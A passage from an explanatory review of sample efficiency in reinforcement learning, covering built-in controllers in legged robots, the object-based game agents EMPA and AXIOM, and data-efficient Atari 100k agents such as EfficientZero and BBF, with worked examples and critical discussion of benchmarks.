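| Wu and colleagues | A1 | Joint targets | 72,000 | 1 hour |
| Smith and colleagues | A1 | Joint targets | 20,000 | 20 minutes |

The run with a built-in gait took the least time but more than twice as many steps as *A Walk in the Park*, because its steps were much shorter. Which of the two was more sample-efficient therefore depends on whether samples are measured in time or in steps. The robots and learning algorithms also differed, so the differences in the table can't be attributed to the gait alone.

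### Thousands of simulated robots

Another way to shorten training is to run many robots at once. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated 4,096 robots on one graphics processor and trained a policy for stairs, slopes and obstacles in under 20 minutes. Each of 1,500 updates used 98,304 steps, which makes about 147 million steps in all. At 50 steps per second, one robot would have needed 34 days. (Smith and colleagues list a tenth as many steps, apparently by mistake.)

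Training in *A Walk in the Park* also took 20 minutes, but used about 7,400 times fewer steps. The task was easier, since each robot learned to walk on only one surface. Parallel simulation saves clock time and avoids wear on the physical robot, but it does not make the learner more sample-efficient.

### The structure in "gait-free" robots

None of these last three systems has a built-in gait, but all of them have a built-in feedback controller. The policy outputs a target angle q* for each joint, and a proportional-derivative (PD) controller turns it into a torque:

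$$\tau = K_p(q^* - q) - K_d\,\dot{q}$$

Here q is the joint's angle and q̇ its speed. With K_p = 100 and K_d = 2, the gains in *CPG-RL*, a stationary joint 0.1 radians from its target receives a torque of 10 newton-metres. If the joint is moving towards the target at 2 radians per second, the torque drops to 6. The joint behaves like a damped spring. A policy can make the robot stand by repeating one suitable posture, whereas a policy that outputs zero torque lets it collapse. The control loop is pre-wired, like the reflexes in DAC's reactive layer, and works before the network has learned anything.

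Smith and colleagues chose several other features that helped their robot learn. They limited each joint to within 0.2 or 0.4 radians (11 or 23 degrees) of a default crouch. If such limits halve the range of every joint, they shrink the space of possible postures by a factor of 2¹², or 4,096. The researchers changed some of these choices to see how much they mattered:

| Choice | Change | Result |
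|---|---|---|
| Limited joint range | No limits | No progress |
| Damping K_d of 10 | Reduced to 1 | Unstable learning |
| Damping K_d of 10 | Raised to 20 | Never reached the target speed |
| Unfiltered joint targets | Added a smoothing filter | Learned less efficiently |
| Default posture from the simulator | A deeper crouch on the real robot | Fewer failures |
| Reward for speed in the robot's own forward direction | Measured speed along the ground instead | Removed the reward for diving onto its head |

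The first four comparisons come from simulation, with ten runs of each version. Without the joint limits, the robot did not learn at all, and adding them had a bigger effect than the choice among the stabilising methods. The finished system also used a ready-made policy for getting up after a fall. The 20,000 steps exclude that policy's training and the simulated runs that guided the design.

DayDreamer's reward specifies the desired posture. Its five terms cover an upright body, the angles of the hips, shoulders and knees, and forward speed. Each term counts only after the robot has mostly satisfied the ones before it, so the robot learns the task in stages. Rudin and colleagues used nine terms, including one that rewards longer steps. To make a two-legged robot walk, they had to add a reward for standing on one foot.

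### How much each layer saves

In *How does the structure embedded in learning policy affect learning quadruped locomotion?*, Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2020) compared three levels of structure on a simulated robot. The first policy set joint torques directly. The second set target positions and stiffnesses for the feet, which a feedback controller then carried out. The third adjusted a complete trotting controller from earlier work. Compared with the first policy, the second needed a third fewer training steps to reach a similar reward, and the last needed three quarters fewer.

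If the torque policy needs 120,000 steps, adding the feedback controller reduces that to 80,000, and also adding the gait reduces it to 30,000. A comparison that starts from joint targets leaves out the reduction from the feedback controller. These figures come from five runs per policy on a robot that moved only in a vertical plane. The policy with the trotting gait also used a different learning algorithm, which may account for part of the second reduction.

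Feedback controllers help, but the evidence from other studies is less consistent. In experiments in *Learning to Locomote* (2020), policies with PD controllers often learned faster at first but sometimes ended with lower rewards than policies that set torques. The survey *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) cites policies that learned to walk by setting torques alone.

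### What a built-in controller costs

A fixed controller can prevent the robot from reaching the solution. If the camera in the peg example is off by 20 millimetres, a correction of at most 5 millimetres cannot reach the hole. Raising the limit makes the hole reachable but gives the learner more possibilities to search. *Bayesian Controller Fusion* (2021) describes the same trade-off in earlier robots. One method allowed only simple, linear corrections to keep the original controller's safety guarantees, which greatly limited how good the final policy could be. Another let the learner change the controller itself, which made it more flexible but weakened the guarantees.

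A built-in gait also suits some tasks better than others. In the 2020 comparison of three levels of structure, the trotting policy needed the least training but generalised worst. A trot generator would give little help to a robot lying on its back, like the one in DayDreamer. Hand-designed foot paths do not adapt to the robot's surroundings, so *Reinforcement Learning with Evolutionary Trajectory Generator* (2021) uses evolution to reshape the generator's paths.

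Pattern generators usually need tuning by an expert or a long automatic search, but leaving out the gait does not remove the human effort. Bellegarda and Ijspeert found that policies without oscillators needed much more tuning of the reward and the simulator. PD gains also need tuning, and *Torque-based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Task-and-Robot Agnostic Learning on Bipedal Robots* (2023) points out that the right values depend on the robot and the task. *ECO* (2026) reports that the gains needed careful tuning before a humanoid's policy would transfer from simulation. The ankles also had to be made softer, because high gains combined with sensor noise made the robot unstable when its feet touched the ground.

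### Robot learning in 2025 and 2026

Most researchers do not train walking policies from scratch on the robot. According to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), nearly all modern work on walking starts in simulation, where falls do no damage. Training there takes many steps. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) reports 1.966 billion for one four-legged robot's policy, or about 15 months of walking at 50 steps per second. That policy is a small MLP with no built-in gait, but it sets joint targets for a PD controller with fixed gains.

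Researchers now often use real experience to correct what a robot learned in simulation. However, *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) warns that simply continuing to train on the robot can make the policy forget what it had learned. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) instead learns a model of the robot's movement from real data and adapts policies inside that model.

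Built-in gaits remain in use. In *Feedback-Modulated Harmonic Policies for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026), one network produces a repeating wave for each joint and sets the weights of a second network, which uses feedback to adjust the movement. The controller runs on a physical robot.

Residual learning systems still start with a competent, fixed controller, but that controller is increasingly a policy trained on demonstrations. *Residual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) used such a policy so that designers would not have to write a controller for each task. In *Res-HIL* (2026), a person steps in where the base policy fails, and the robot learns corrections from those interventions.

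Demonstrations can also replace trial and error altogether. In *Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration* (2026), a Unitree Go2 learned each of several walking tasks from at most two five-second recordings of an expert, or 500 data points. That is a fortieth of the steps in *A Walk in the Park*. The recordings were made on flat indoor ground, but the robot also walked on bricks and grass. The 500 points do not include whatever experience or engineering went into the expert.

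## Agents that start with assumptions about objects

Two game-playing agents, EMPA and AXIOM, start with the assumptions that the world consists of separate objects, that objects of the same type behave alike, and that objects affect each other mainly when they come into contact. People seem to rely on similar assumptions, since they were slower at the disguised platform game when decoys hid which things were objects.

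### Core knowledge

Both agents draw on the work of the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. In *Core Knowledge*, Spelke and Kinzler (2007) propose that people have a few separate systems of core knowledge, which represent objects, agents, number and space, and that people build new skills and beliefs on these systems. Spelke and Kinzler reject the views that people have a single general-purpose learning system or a great many specialised ones.

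Infants expect objects to persist and move smoothly, as Lake and colleagues noted. They also expect objects to hold together and to affect each other only by touching. They do not apply these rules to agents. Spelke (1994) counts such expectations as knowledge only if the infant uses them to infer something it cannot perceive. By that standard, she finds that infants have knowledge of objects at three months.

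Researchers usually study these expectations by measuring how long infants look at different events. Harvard Magazine's *The building blocks of how babies reason* describes an experiment in which ten-month-olds watched a cartoon sphere cross easy or difficult barriers to reach two objects. The infants seemed to infer that the sphere placed more value on the object it worked harder to reach.

A programmer can turn such expectations into limits on an agent's world model. EMPA can represent a rule about what happens when two objects touch, but not one about objects affecting each other at a distance. AXIOM gives each visible object only a 1% chance of disappearing in any frame, which builds in the assumption that objects persist.

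### EMPA's language for game rules

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, built EMPA, the Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent. It describes each game in part of an existing programming language for simple video games, the Video Game Description Language. A description has three parts:

| Part | What it specifies | Example |
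|---|---|---|
| Objects | How each type moves by itself | Missiles move two squares to the right at each step |
| Interactions | What happens when two types touch | A spider destroys the player |
| Endings | When the player wins or loses | The player wins when no diamonds are left |

An object can also have a simple goal, such as chasing or avoiding objects of another type. EMPA considers 14 kinds of interaction, including blocking, destroying and teleporting. A rule can have a condition, so that a door, for example, opens only for a player with a key. EMPA considers only endings in which the number of objects of some type falls to zero.

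Even with these limits, a game with ten types of object could have more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ descriptions. EMPA does not have to compare them all, because it learns the movements, interactions and endings separately. Ten types form only 45 pairs, so if no rule has a condition, 45 collisions are enough to show how each type interacts with every other.

### How a few collisions settle a rule

EMPA judges a set of rules θ by how well it explains the states s the agent has seen, given its actions a:

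$$p(\theta \mid s, a) \propto p(s \mid \theta, a)\, p(\theta)$$

All sets of rules start with the same prior probability p(θ). When objects collide, the likelihood p(s | θ, a) is multiplied by 1 − ε if the rules predicted exactly what happened, and by the small number ε otherwise.

Suppose the player meets a blue block that could be a wall, food or a danger. A wall would stop the player, food would disappear, and a danger would destroy the player. Each possibility starts with a probability of one third, and ε is 0.1. The player touches the block and stops. The probability that it is a wall is now

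$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1} \approx 0.82$$

A second collision with the same result raises this to 98%, and a third to 99.7%. Because EMPA assumes that all blue blocks behave alike, the conclusion applies to every blue block in the game, including those in later levels.

In practice EMPA needs even less evidence, usually a single collision, because it assumes that a collision always has the same effect under the same conditions and keeps only the most probable interaction rule. If a blue block later disappears when the player touches it, EMPA looks for a condition that explains the change, such as a key the player was carrying. This works well in predictable games, but if blocks gave way at random, EMPA would look for a condition that did not exist. Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge that people can still learn when such assumptions fail, and suggest extending EMPA to handle chance.

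### Exploring by contact and planning ahead

Because one collision is so informative, EMPA explores by trying to bring about each kind of contact it has not yet seen. In the game Zelda, the player must fetch a key and take it to a door while avoiding spiders. EMPA first watches how the spiders move, then plans a path to each type of object. After picking up the key, it tries to touch everything again, because the key might have changed what the other objects do. It then discovers that touching the door wins the level. On the next level, it can immediately plan a route to the key and the door in their new places.

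To plan, EMPA uses its most probable rules as a simulator and searches through possible futures. It scores each future on whether it wins the game, makes partial progress, or brings the agent closer to its next target. If the goal is to collect all the diamonds, for instance, a future scores higher when fewer diamonds remain or when the agent is nearer to one. EMPA discards simulated states that contain nothing new.

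This search replaces some real experience with computation. A long-term search initially covers up to 1,000 imagined states, and the limit doubles after repeated failures. Tsividis and colleagues allowed EMPA up to 24 hours of computing time per game and counted only its real actions as experience.

### EMPA against people and deep learning

The test used 90 games with four to six levels each. Tsividis and colleagues took 17 games from an existing competition, designed ten more, and made variants of all 27. They recruited 300 people to play six games each, which gave 20 players per game. The objects were plain coloured blocks, and the colours differed between players. People therefore could not recognise a key or a spider, but they could still see separate objects and tell which ones looked alike.

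The researchers measured learning efficiency as

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{levels won}}{\text{levels in the game}} \times \frac{\text{levels won}}{\text{steps taken}}$$

In Bait, a puzzle about pushing boxes into holes, EMPA won all five levels in fewer than 1,000 steps, for a score of at least 1 × 5/1,000 = 0.005. Double DQN, an improved version of DQN, took 250,000 steps to win two levels and won no more levels within a million steps. Even if we count only the steps up to its second win, its score is 0.4 × 2/250,000 = 0.0000032, about 1,600 times lower than EMPA's.

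EMPA was more efficient than people in about two thirds of the 90 games, and its efficiency was within a factor of ten of theirs in 79. Double DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games, more than 1,000 times in 45, and more than 10,000 times in 22. People and EMPA touched deadly objects only a few times, whereas Double DQN typically did so hundreds or thousands of times before it learned to avoid them.

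These ratios are weak evidence of how efficient deep learning could be. People usually finished a game within 1,000 actions, while Double DQN gradually reduced its share of random actions over its first 100,000 steps. Rainbow, a later agent that combines several improvements to DQN, did no better on average, and it was set to store 20,000 steps of experience before it began to learn. Tsividis and colleagues ran both agents themselves and say they did not intend either as a serious competing account of human learning.

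EMPA also had much more informative input. It received a list of the objects, their positions and their interactions, and the researchers told it which object was the player and which were walls. Double DQN received images of 64 by 64 pixels and had to learn to interpret them.

The ablations show that this input alone does not explain EMPA's success. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced EMPA's planned exploration with random actions, it did not win a single level in many games and failed about as often as Double DQN. Removing parts of the planner also caused failures. These weakened versions still had the object list and the rule language, which means much of the benefit came from using that knowledge to explore and plan. But no version lacked the rule language, and no deep learning agent received the object list, so the experiment cannot show how much experience either one saved.

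The rule language also suited the test unusually well, because all 90 games were written in it. EMPA had to learn the rules of each game, but it started with most of the kinds of rule that a game could have. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work in environments that match its assumptions less closely.

### How AXIOM finds objects in pixels

AXIOM (Heins et al., 2025) has to find the objects itself. It is based on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent acts both to get what it prefers and to reduce its uncertainty. It uses four mixture models and no neural network. A mixture model explains data as coming from several clusters, each with a simple probability distribution.

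1. The slot mixture model separates objects. It describes every pixel by its colour and position, and assigns it to one of up to 32 slots. Each slot represents an object as a patch with a position, a size and a colour.
2. The identity mixture model sorts objects into types by colour and size, so that AXIOM can apply what it learns about one coin to all coins.
3. The transition mixture model predicts motion. It builds up a shared collection of simple movements, such as falling or sliding to the left.
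4. The recurrent mixture model learns when each movement occurs and when it brings a reward. It takes into account the object's type, position and speed, the agent's action, and the type and distance of the nearest object.

Each movement is a linear rule:

$$x_t = D_l\, x_{t-1} + b_l$$

Here x is a list of ten numbers that describe an object, including its position and velocity, and D_l and b_l define movement l. Suppose a ball is at horizontal position 40 and moves two pixels to the right at each step. One rule predicts positions 42, 44 and 46. When the ball reaches a paddle, the recurrent model predicts a switch to another rule that moves it left. AXIOM can represent a bounce as two straight movements and a condition for switching between them.

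The models start almost empty and grow during play. For each new observation y, AXIOM finds the existing cluster that explains it best. It adds y to that cluster if the cluster's log-density for y is at least

$$\tau = \log p_0(y) + \log \alpha$$

where p₀(y) is the density that an empty new cluster would give y, and α controls how readily the model grows. If p₀(y) is 0.01 and α is 0.1, an existing cluster needs a density of at least 0.001. A cluster with a density of 0.02 would take the observation, but if the best one offered only 0.0001, AXIOM would create a new cluster. A single surprising event can therefore change the model at once, whereas a neural network usually needs many small updates.

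If AXIOM only added clusters, it would end up with a long list of separate events. So every 500 frames, it tries merging similar clusters in the recurrent model, and keeps a merge if the predictions of rewards and movements do not get worse. In a game like Breakout, AXIOM might lose one point when the ball passes the paddle on the left, and later another when it passes on the right. Merging the clusters for these two events lets AXIOM predict the same loss anywhere along the bottom of the screen.

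To choose an action, AXIOM simulates 512 action sequences of 32 steps each. It scores each sequence by its predicted reward, plus a smaller bonus for how much AXIOM would learn about the game from it.

### AXIOM's results at 10,000 steps

Heins and colleagues compared AXIOM with two deep learning agents on ten games they designed. BBF is a general-purpose agent known for learning Atari games from two hours of play. DreamerV3, like the agent in *DayDreamer*, learns a world model with neural networks. The table gives the total reward over 10,000 steps, averaged over ten runs. The last two columns show AXIOM without merging and AXIOM without the information bonus.

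| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | No merging | No bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate (fly between pipes) | −90 | −90 | −114 | −87 | −71 |
| Bounce (like Pong) | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| Cross (cross a busy road) | −68 | −48 | −27 | −34 | −7 |
| Drive (avoid other cars) | −49 | −37 | −45 | −67 | −32 |
| Explode (catch falling bombs) | 180 | 101 | 35 | 165 | 190 |
| Fruits (catch fruit, avoid rocks) | 182 | 86 | 60 | 141 | 200 |
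| Gold (collect coins, avoid dogs) | 190 | −26 | −21 | 45 | 207 |
| Hunt (collect items, avoid obstacles) | 206 | 4 | 6 | 48 | 216 |
| Impact (like Breakout) | 189 | 122 | 168 | 197 | 181 |
| Jump (jump over obstacles) | −55 | −96 | −55 | −45 | −43 |

In Heins and colleagues' figures, AXIOM led in six games, tied for the lead in Aviate and Jump, and came last in Cross and Drive. These figures do not support their claim that it matched or beat both rivals in every game. AXIOM's lead in Impact is uncertain because DreamerV3's results there varied widely between runs.

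AXIOM's advantage is very large in Gold and Hunt. Over 100,000 steps in Hunt, BBF eventually reached the score that AXIOM had reached after 10,000, so AXIOM needed as little as a tenth of the experience, while DreamerV3 made no measurable progress. In Gold, both agents improved over 100,000 steps but levelled off below AXIOM's score.

Merging matters most in these two games, where the player moves freely around the screen. Without it, AXIOM's score fell from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt. An agent that treats each place separately has to relearn in each one that dogs are dangerous.

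The information bonus helped in Bounce but lowered the average score in eight of the ten games. Collisions with harmful objects are informative at first, so the bonus led AXIOM to seek them out. In Cross, the version without the bonus scored best because it stopped trying to cross the road after a few collisions, not because it learned the task better.

Heins and colleagues also tested a version of AXIOM in which they set the distance at which objects interact, instead of letting the agent learn it. Its average score was higher in nine games and almost the same in Gold. This suggests that more built-in knowledge can further reduce the experience an agent needs, but they had to tune the distance for each game, and the 10,000 steps do not include any play used for tuning.

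All of these ablations keep the assumption that the world consists of objects, so the evidence for it comes from comparing AXIOM with BBF and DreamerV3, which also differ from AXIOM in how they learn, explore and plan. As with EMPA, the researchers ran the competing agents themselves. They kept most of BBF's published settings, which its designers had chosen for runs ten times as long.

### Games that fit the assumptions

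The games used to test AXIOM suit its assumptions, because they contain single-colour shapes that move along continuous paths and interact only occasionally. *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models* (2025) describes AXIOM's combination of separate objects, rare interactions and locally linear motion as typical of arcade games. Heins and colleagues deliberately chose simple graphics so they could study how AXIOM learns movement and control without also solving the problem of recognising complex objects. The results are therefore good evidence that an object-based agent can learn quickly when its assumptions are correct, but they do not show how it would perform when those assumptions are wrong.

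Cluttered or detailed images would probably cause errors at the first stage. Because AXIOM represents an object as a patch of roughly one colour, it might split a figure with a red hat and a blue coat into two objects, or treat two touching coins as one. Its predictions of type, motion and interaction would then start from the wrong objects. Similarly, infants often lose track of things that do not hold together, such as non-solid substances.

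A milder version of this problem appeared when Heins and colleagues changed the games' colours after 5,000 steps. AXIOM often treated familiar objects as new types, and its score fell while it relearned how they behaved. Making AXIOM ignore colour helped in games where shape was enough to identify an object, but not in Hunt or Fruits, where good and bad objects have the same shape. The colour change did not affect BBF, perhaps because BBF had learned little by then.

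An object-based agent can handle more complex images by using a pretrained vision model to identify the objects. Heins and colleagues cite OC-STORM, which does this, but its count of game steps does not include the vision model's training.

AXIOM's developers also had a commercial interest in its success. Its lead researchers worked at VERSES, a publicly traded company that sold AI technology. In June 2026, VERSES AI (2026) announced that it was discontinuing its AI operations and looking for strategic alternatives. This makes further development by the company unlikely, but it is not evidence against AXIOM's results. Since the code for the agent and the games is public, other researchers can check the comparison and try AXIOM on games that its designers did not choose.

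*Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) combines object-based models with a planning method that explores many possible futures. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger (2026) gave a program without neural networks a set of pattern detectors inspired by core knowledge. It solved 13.33% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract reasoning, using about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. These puzzles are static, so the result does not measure how much interaction with an environment an agent needs.

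Heins and colleagues say AXIOM's main limitation is its hand-designed assumptions, and they hope later systems will learn such assumptions from data. Pretrained models can also supply this knowledge. In *Tycho* (2026), language models write the rules of unfamiliar games as programs.

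## General-purpose agents that learn Atari games from two hours of play

While some researchers built knowledge of objects into their agents, others kept DQN's basic design and tried to make it learn more from each step. They usually measure progress on Atari 100k, which Kaiser and colleagues introduced in 2019. The test has 26 games and allows an agent 100,000 steps (just under two hours of play) on each. Feigenbaum and colleagues point out that these games do not require advanced exploration or memory. Montezuma's Revenge, for example, is not among them.

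### More updates from the same steps

Kaiser and colleagues presented the test with an agent called SimPLe. It learns to predict the next screen and reward, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains on those predictions. After every 6,400 real steps, the algorithm trains for at least 800,000 simulated ones. SimPLe was far more sample-efficient than a version of Rainbow, the improved DQN, that Kaiser and colleagues had tuned for small amounts of data.

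Kielak (2019), in *Importance of Using Appropriate Baselines for Evaluation of Data-Efficiency*, argued that the comparison was unfair. Imagined games contain no information beyond what was in the real steps, but they let the agent update its network far more often. By Kielak's count, SimPLe multiplied the number of updates per real step by 126. Kielak therefore let Rainbow make eight updates per step, instead of one every four steps, and adjusted a few related settings. After 100,000 steps, this agent beat SimPLe in 13 of the 26 games and lost in the rest. It trained within a day, while SimPLe took more than three weeks.

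Much of SimPLe's apparent advantage therefore came from the extra updates. The world model may still have contributed something, because the two agents were good at different games. SimPLe scored about three times as much as Kielak's Rainbow in Crazy Climber, but about a twelfth as much in Kangaroo.

Kielak found a similar problem with Episodic Backward Update, the method that passes rewards back through a whole remembered episode. It beat the standard DQN in 20 of 25 games but beat a DQN with four times as many updates in only 14.

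### Predicting future representations

Extra updates do not help much when the agent has hardly seen a reward. Self-Predictive Representations, or SPR (2020), adds a second task that needs no reward. The network turns each screen into a list of numbers z, its representation of that screen. It then learns to predict the representations of the next few screens from the current one and the actions a:

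$$\hat z_{t+1} = g(z_t, a_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+k+1} = g(\hat z_{t+k}, a_{t+k})$$

$$L = \sum_{k=1}^{K} d\big(\hat z_{t+k},\, z'_{t+k}\big)$$

Here z′ is the representation that the network, or a slowly changing copy of it, computes for the screen that actually appeared. The function d measures the mismatch, and K is typically 5.

In Breakout, for instance, the ball covers only a few pixels, and until the agent scores, no reward trains it to represent the ball. Training the agent to predict future screens encourages it to represent the ball, because the ball affects what happens next. Prediction also provides a learning signal at every step, whether or not the agent earns a reward.

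In *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out that self-prediction rewards representations for being predictable without tying them to what is on the screen. They got better average results on 28 simulated control tasks by also predicting the next image.

### Planning in a learned model

EfficientZero (2021) adds planning. Like SimPLe, it learns a world model, but its model predicts representations instead of screens, and the agent uses the model to look ahead before each action. If the agent's value estimates favour moving left but the model predicts that an enemy will be there two steps later, the agent can avoid the enemy without first having to correct those estimates through repeated collisions.

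With 18 actions, there are about 1.9 million possible sequences of five steps, too many to check. EfficientZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which extends the most promising sequences and spends little time on the others.

EfficientZero was the first agent to reach human level on Atari 100k, as measured by the interquartile mean. Its search and a self-prediction task very similar to SPR's both contributed to this result. It used about 512 processor cores and four graphics processors for 8.5 hours. Its results were uneven across games, averaging 25,558 points in Asterix, three times the human score, but only 296 in Frostbite, where first-time human players averaged 356.

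EfficientZero V2 (2024) extended the method to continuous actions, such as the joint movements of a simulated robot. Feigenbaum and colleagues cite it among recent world-model agents with strong results.

### The primacy bias and periodic resets

Agents without search kept having trouble with heavy reuse of data. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that agents overfit their first experiences and then fail to learn from later ones. Mila (2022), the Montreal research institute where they worked, compares this to how people think better of someone described as "smart, diligent, critical, impulsive, and jealous" than of someone described with the same words in reverse order.

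Nikishin and colleagues demonstrated the bias with a simulated four-legged robot. They let the agent collect 100 steps, updated its network 100,000 times on those steps alone, and then continued with normal training. The agent still had not recovered almost a million steps later.

An agent that plays badly also collects poor data, which might have explained the failure. To check, the researchers gave a new agent with random weights the recorded experience of an agent that had failed because it made nine updates per step. The new agent learned quickly, so the data was good enough, but the old network could no longer learn from it.

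Their remedy is to reset the last layers of the network to random values at regular intervals but keep the recorded experience. Performance drops after each reset but usually recovers within a few thousand steps, because the agent can relearn from all of that experience. When the researchers also erased the experience, performance suffered badly.

Resetting only SPR's final layer every 20,000 steps raised its interquartile mean on Atari 100k from 0.38 to 0.48 without any additional play. Resets made little difference on tasks where the agent had not overfitted, such as making a simulated cheetah run.

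### BBF and larger networks

Resets made it practical to reuse data much more. SR-SPR (2023) combined them with SPR and could make up to 16 updates per step. In *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023), Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues then tested whether a larger network would also help such an agent. Enlarging SR-SPR's network alone made its scores collapse, and their agent, BBF, needed several other changes before a larger network helped.

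BBF has a 15-layer convolutional network with each layer four times its usual width, and it makes eight updates per step, 32 times as many as DQN. Every 40,000 updates, or about five and a half minutes of play, it replaces its final layers with random weights and moves each weight θ in the convolutional layers halfway towards a new random value:

$$\theta \leftarrow 0.5\,\theta + 0.5\,\theta_{\text{random}}$$

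SR-SPR moved these weights only 20% of the way. BBF also pulls all its weights slightly towards zero during training, which makes it less likely to fit noise in the data.

After each reset, the agent has to relearn quickly without settling for rough value estimates. BBF handles this by changing how far ahead its targets look. A target that looks n steps ahead is

$$y = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1} + \gamma^n \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+n}, a')$$

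With n = 10, one update can carry a reward back ten steps instead of one. But the target then includes ten actions that the agent took earlier, perhaps badly, so longer targets lead to less accurate values in the end. BBF starts with n = 10 after a reset and reduces it to 3 over the next 10,000 updates.

Over the same period, it raises the discount factor γ from 0.97 to 0.997, which increases the weight of a reward 100 steps away from 5% of its value to 74%. The agent can therefore learn about immediate rewards before it gives much weight to distant ones.

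Schwarzer and colleagues removed these features one at a time. Resets were clearly important, and performance fell substantially without self-prediction. It also fell without a target network, the older copy of the weights that DQN uses to keep its targets steady. Researchers had left the target network out of several earlier Atari 100k agents because they considered it unnecessary.

BBF reached about the same interquartile mean score as EfficientZero with less than a quarter of the GPU time and without planning. An agent can therefore reach human-level scores from two hours of play without planning, at least in these games.

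### Results from 2026

Three papers from 2026 report interquartile means close to or above 1. In January, *From Observations to Events* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a world model to predict both the next screen and which pixels would change noticeably. Adding the pixel-change prediction to an existing agent, Simulus, raised its interquartile mean from 0.91 to 1.00. Peng and colleagues call this the first superhuman result for an agent with a world model, but they left agents with lookahead out of their comparison, and one of those, EfficientZero, had already reached 1.02.

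In August, Chen and colleagues published an agent to counter the instabilities they had found in value estimates. When an action has just earned a reward, the agent can't assume it will repeat that action when it calculates its target, which breaks the cycle that inflates estimates. It also resets a layer only when a few of that layer's weights have grown much larger than the rest.

The November paper by Feigenbaum and colleagues combines five copies of BBF in an agent called MeanQ-BBF. Each copy has its own replay memory, and the agent averages the copies' value estimates to choose actions and compute targets. Averaging makes the estimates less noisy. If the five copies' errors were independent, the standard deviation of their average would be about 45% of that of a single error.

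The table gives human-normalised scores on the 26 games. The SimPLe figures are calculated from the game scores Kielak lists. The means, medians and counts for the two agents with two updates per step are calculated from Feigenbaum and colleagues' average score in each game.

| Agent | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean | Games above human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe (2019) | 0.33 | 0.13 | – | 1 |
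| SPR (2020) | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 6 |
| EfficientZero (2021) | 1.95 | 1.12 | 1.02 | 14 |
| SR-SPR (2023) | 1.27 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 9 |
| BBF (2023), 8 updates per step | 2.25 | 0.92 | 1.05 | 12 |
| Peng and colleagues (2026) | 1.82 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 12 |
| Chen and colleagues (2026) | 1.80 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 14 |
| BBF, 2 updates per step | 1.97 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 9 |
| MeanQ-BBF (2026), 2 updates per step | 2.00 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 10 |

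Feigenbaum and colleagues lacked the computing resources to run eight updates per step, so MeanQ-BBF should be compared with the version of BBF directly above it. The ensemble raised the interquartile mean from 0.84 to 0.96 but used about eight times as much computation. A single BBF network of roughly the same total size scored only 0.72 and took even longer to train, so the gain depended on how the extra computation was used.

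Chen and colleagues' agent has the highest interquartile mean in the table, but it is only 0.02 above the 2023 version of BBF, which has a much higher mean. On this evidence, scores rose quickly until 2023 and have changed little since.

### What a human-level average leaves out

An interquartile mean of 1 does not mean that an agent plays every game as well as a person. BBF is below the human reference in 14 of the 26 games, sometimes by a huge margin:

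| Game | Human | BBF | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 30.5 | 370.6 | 12.81 |
| Demon Attack | 1,971 | 13,341 | 7.25 |
| Boxing | 12.1 | 85.8 | 7.14 |
| Frostbite | 4,335 | 2,385 | 0.54 |
| Alien | 7,128 | 1,173 | 0.14 |
| Seaquest | 42,055 | 1,233 | 0.03 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 40.5 | 0.0002 |

The first three games contribute 1.05 to BBF's mean of 2.25. In Private Eye, where the player searches a city for clues and stolen goods, BBF plays hardly better than random.

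The human reference scores are also low enough that many people could beat them. In Lake and colleagues' informal Frostbite test, both players passed the reference score within 20 minutes and reached more than twice BBF's average score. Published reference scores also differ. Kielak lists human scores of 4.3 in Boxing and 9.3 in Pong, while Schwarzer and colleagues list 12.1 and 14.6. SimPLe is above human level in three games by Kielak's scores but in only one by Schwarzer and colleagues'.

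Researchers have also tuned their agents on the same 26 games for years, and the 100,000-step count does not include that experience. Schwarzer and colleagues' ablations used 15 runs per game, so testing a single change took 39 million steps, or about a month of continuous play. A designer who uses those results to choose a discount factor gives the agent knowledge from these games before it starts playing them.

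BBF's settings seem to work beyond the games used to choose them. Schwarzer and colleagues tested BBF on 29 other Atari games, with a 25% chance at each step that the game would repeat the previous action instead of the chosen one. These games were considerably harder for both BBF and DQN. On both the original and new games, BBF roughly matched a DQN that had trained on 500 times as much data. Most of BBF's design choices helped even more on the new games. This is good evidence against narrow overfitting to the benchmark, though all the games come from the same console.

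Each agent also starts learning each game with random weights, so training on 25 games does not prepare it for the 26th. *Mixture-of-World Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a single agent on all 26 games at once. The agent contains several specialised networks and learns which ones to use for each game. Its mean score was 1.10, compared with 1.14 for 26 separately trained copies of STORM, the agent it builds on, and it took up half as much storage. It still played every game for 100,000 steps, so it needed no less experience, and the experiment did not test whether it would learn a new game faster.

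### Physical Atari

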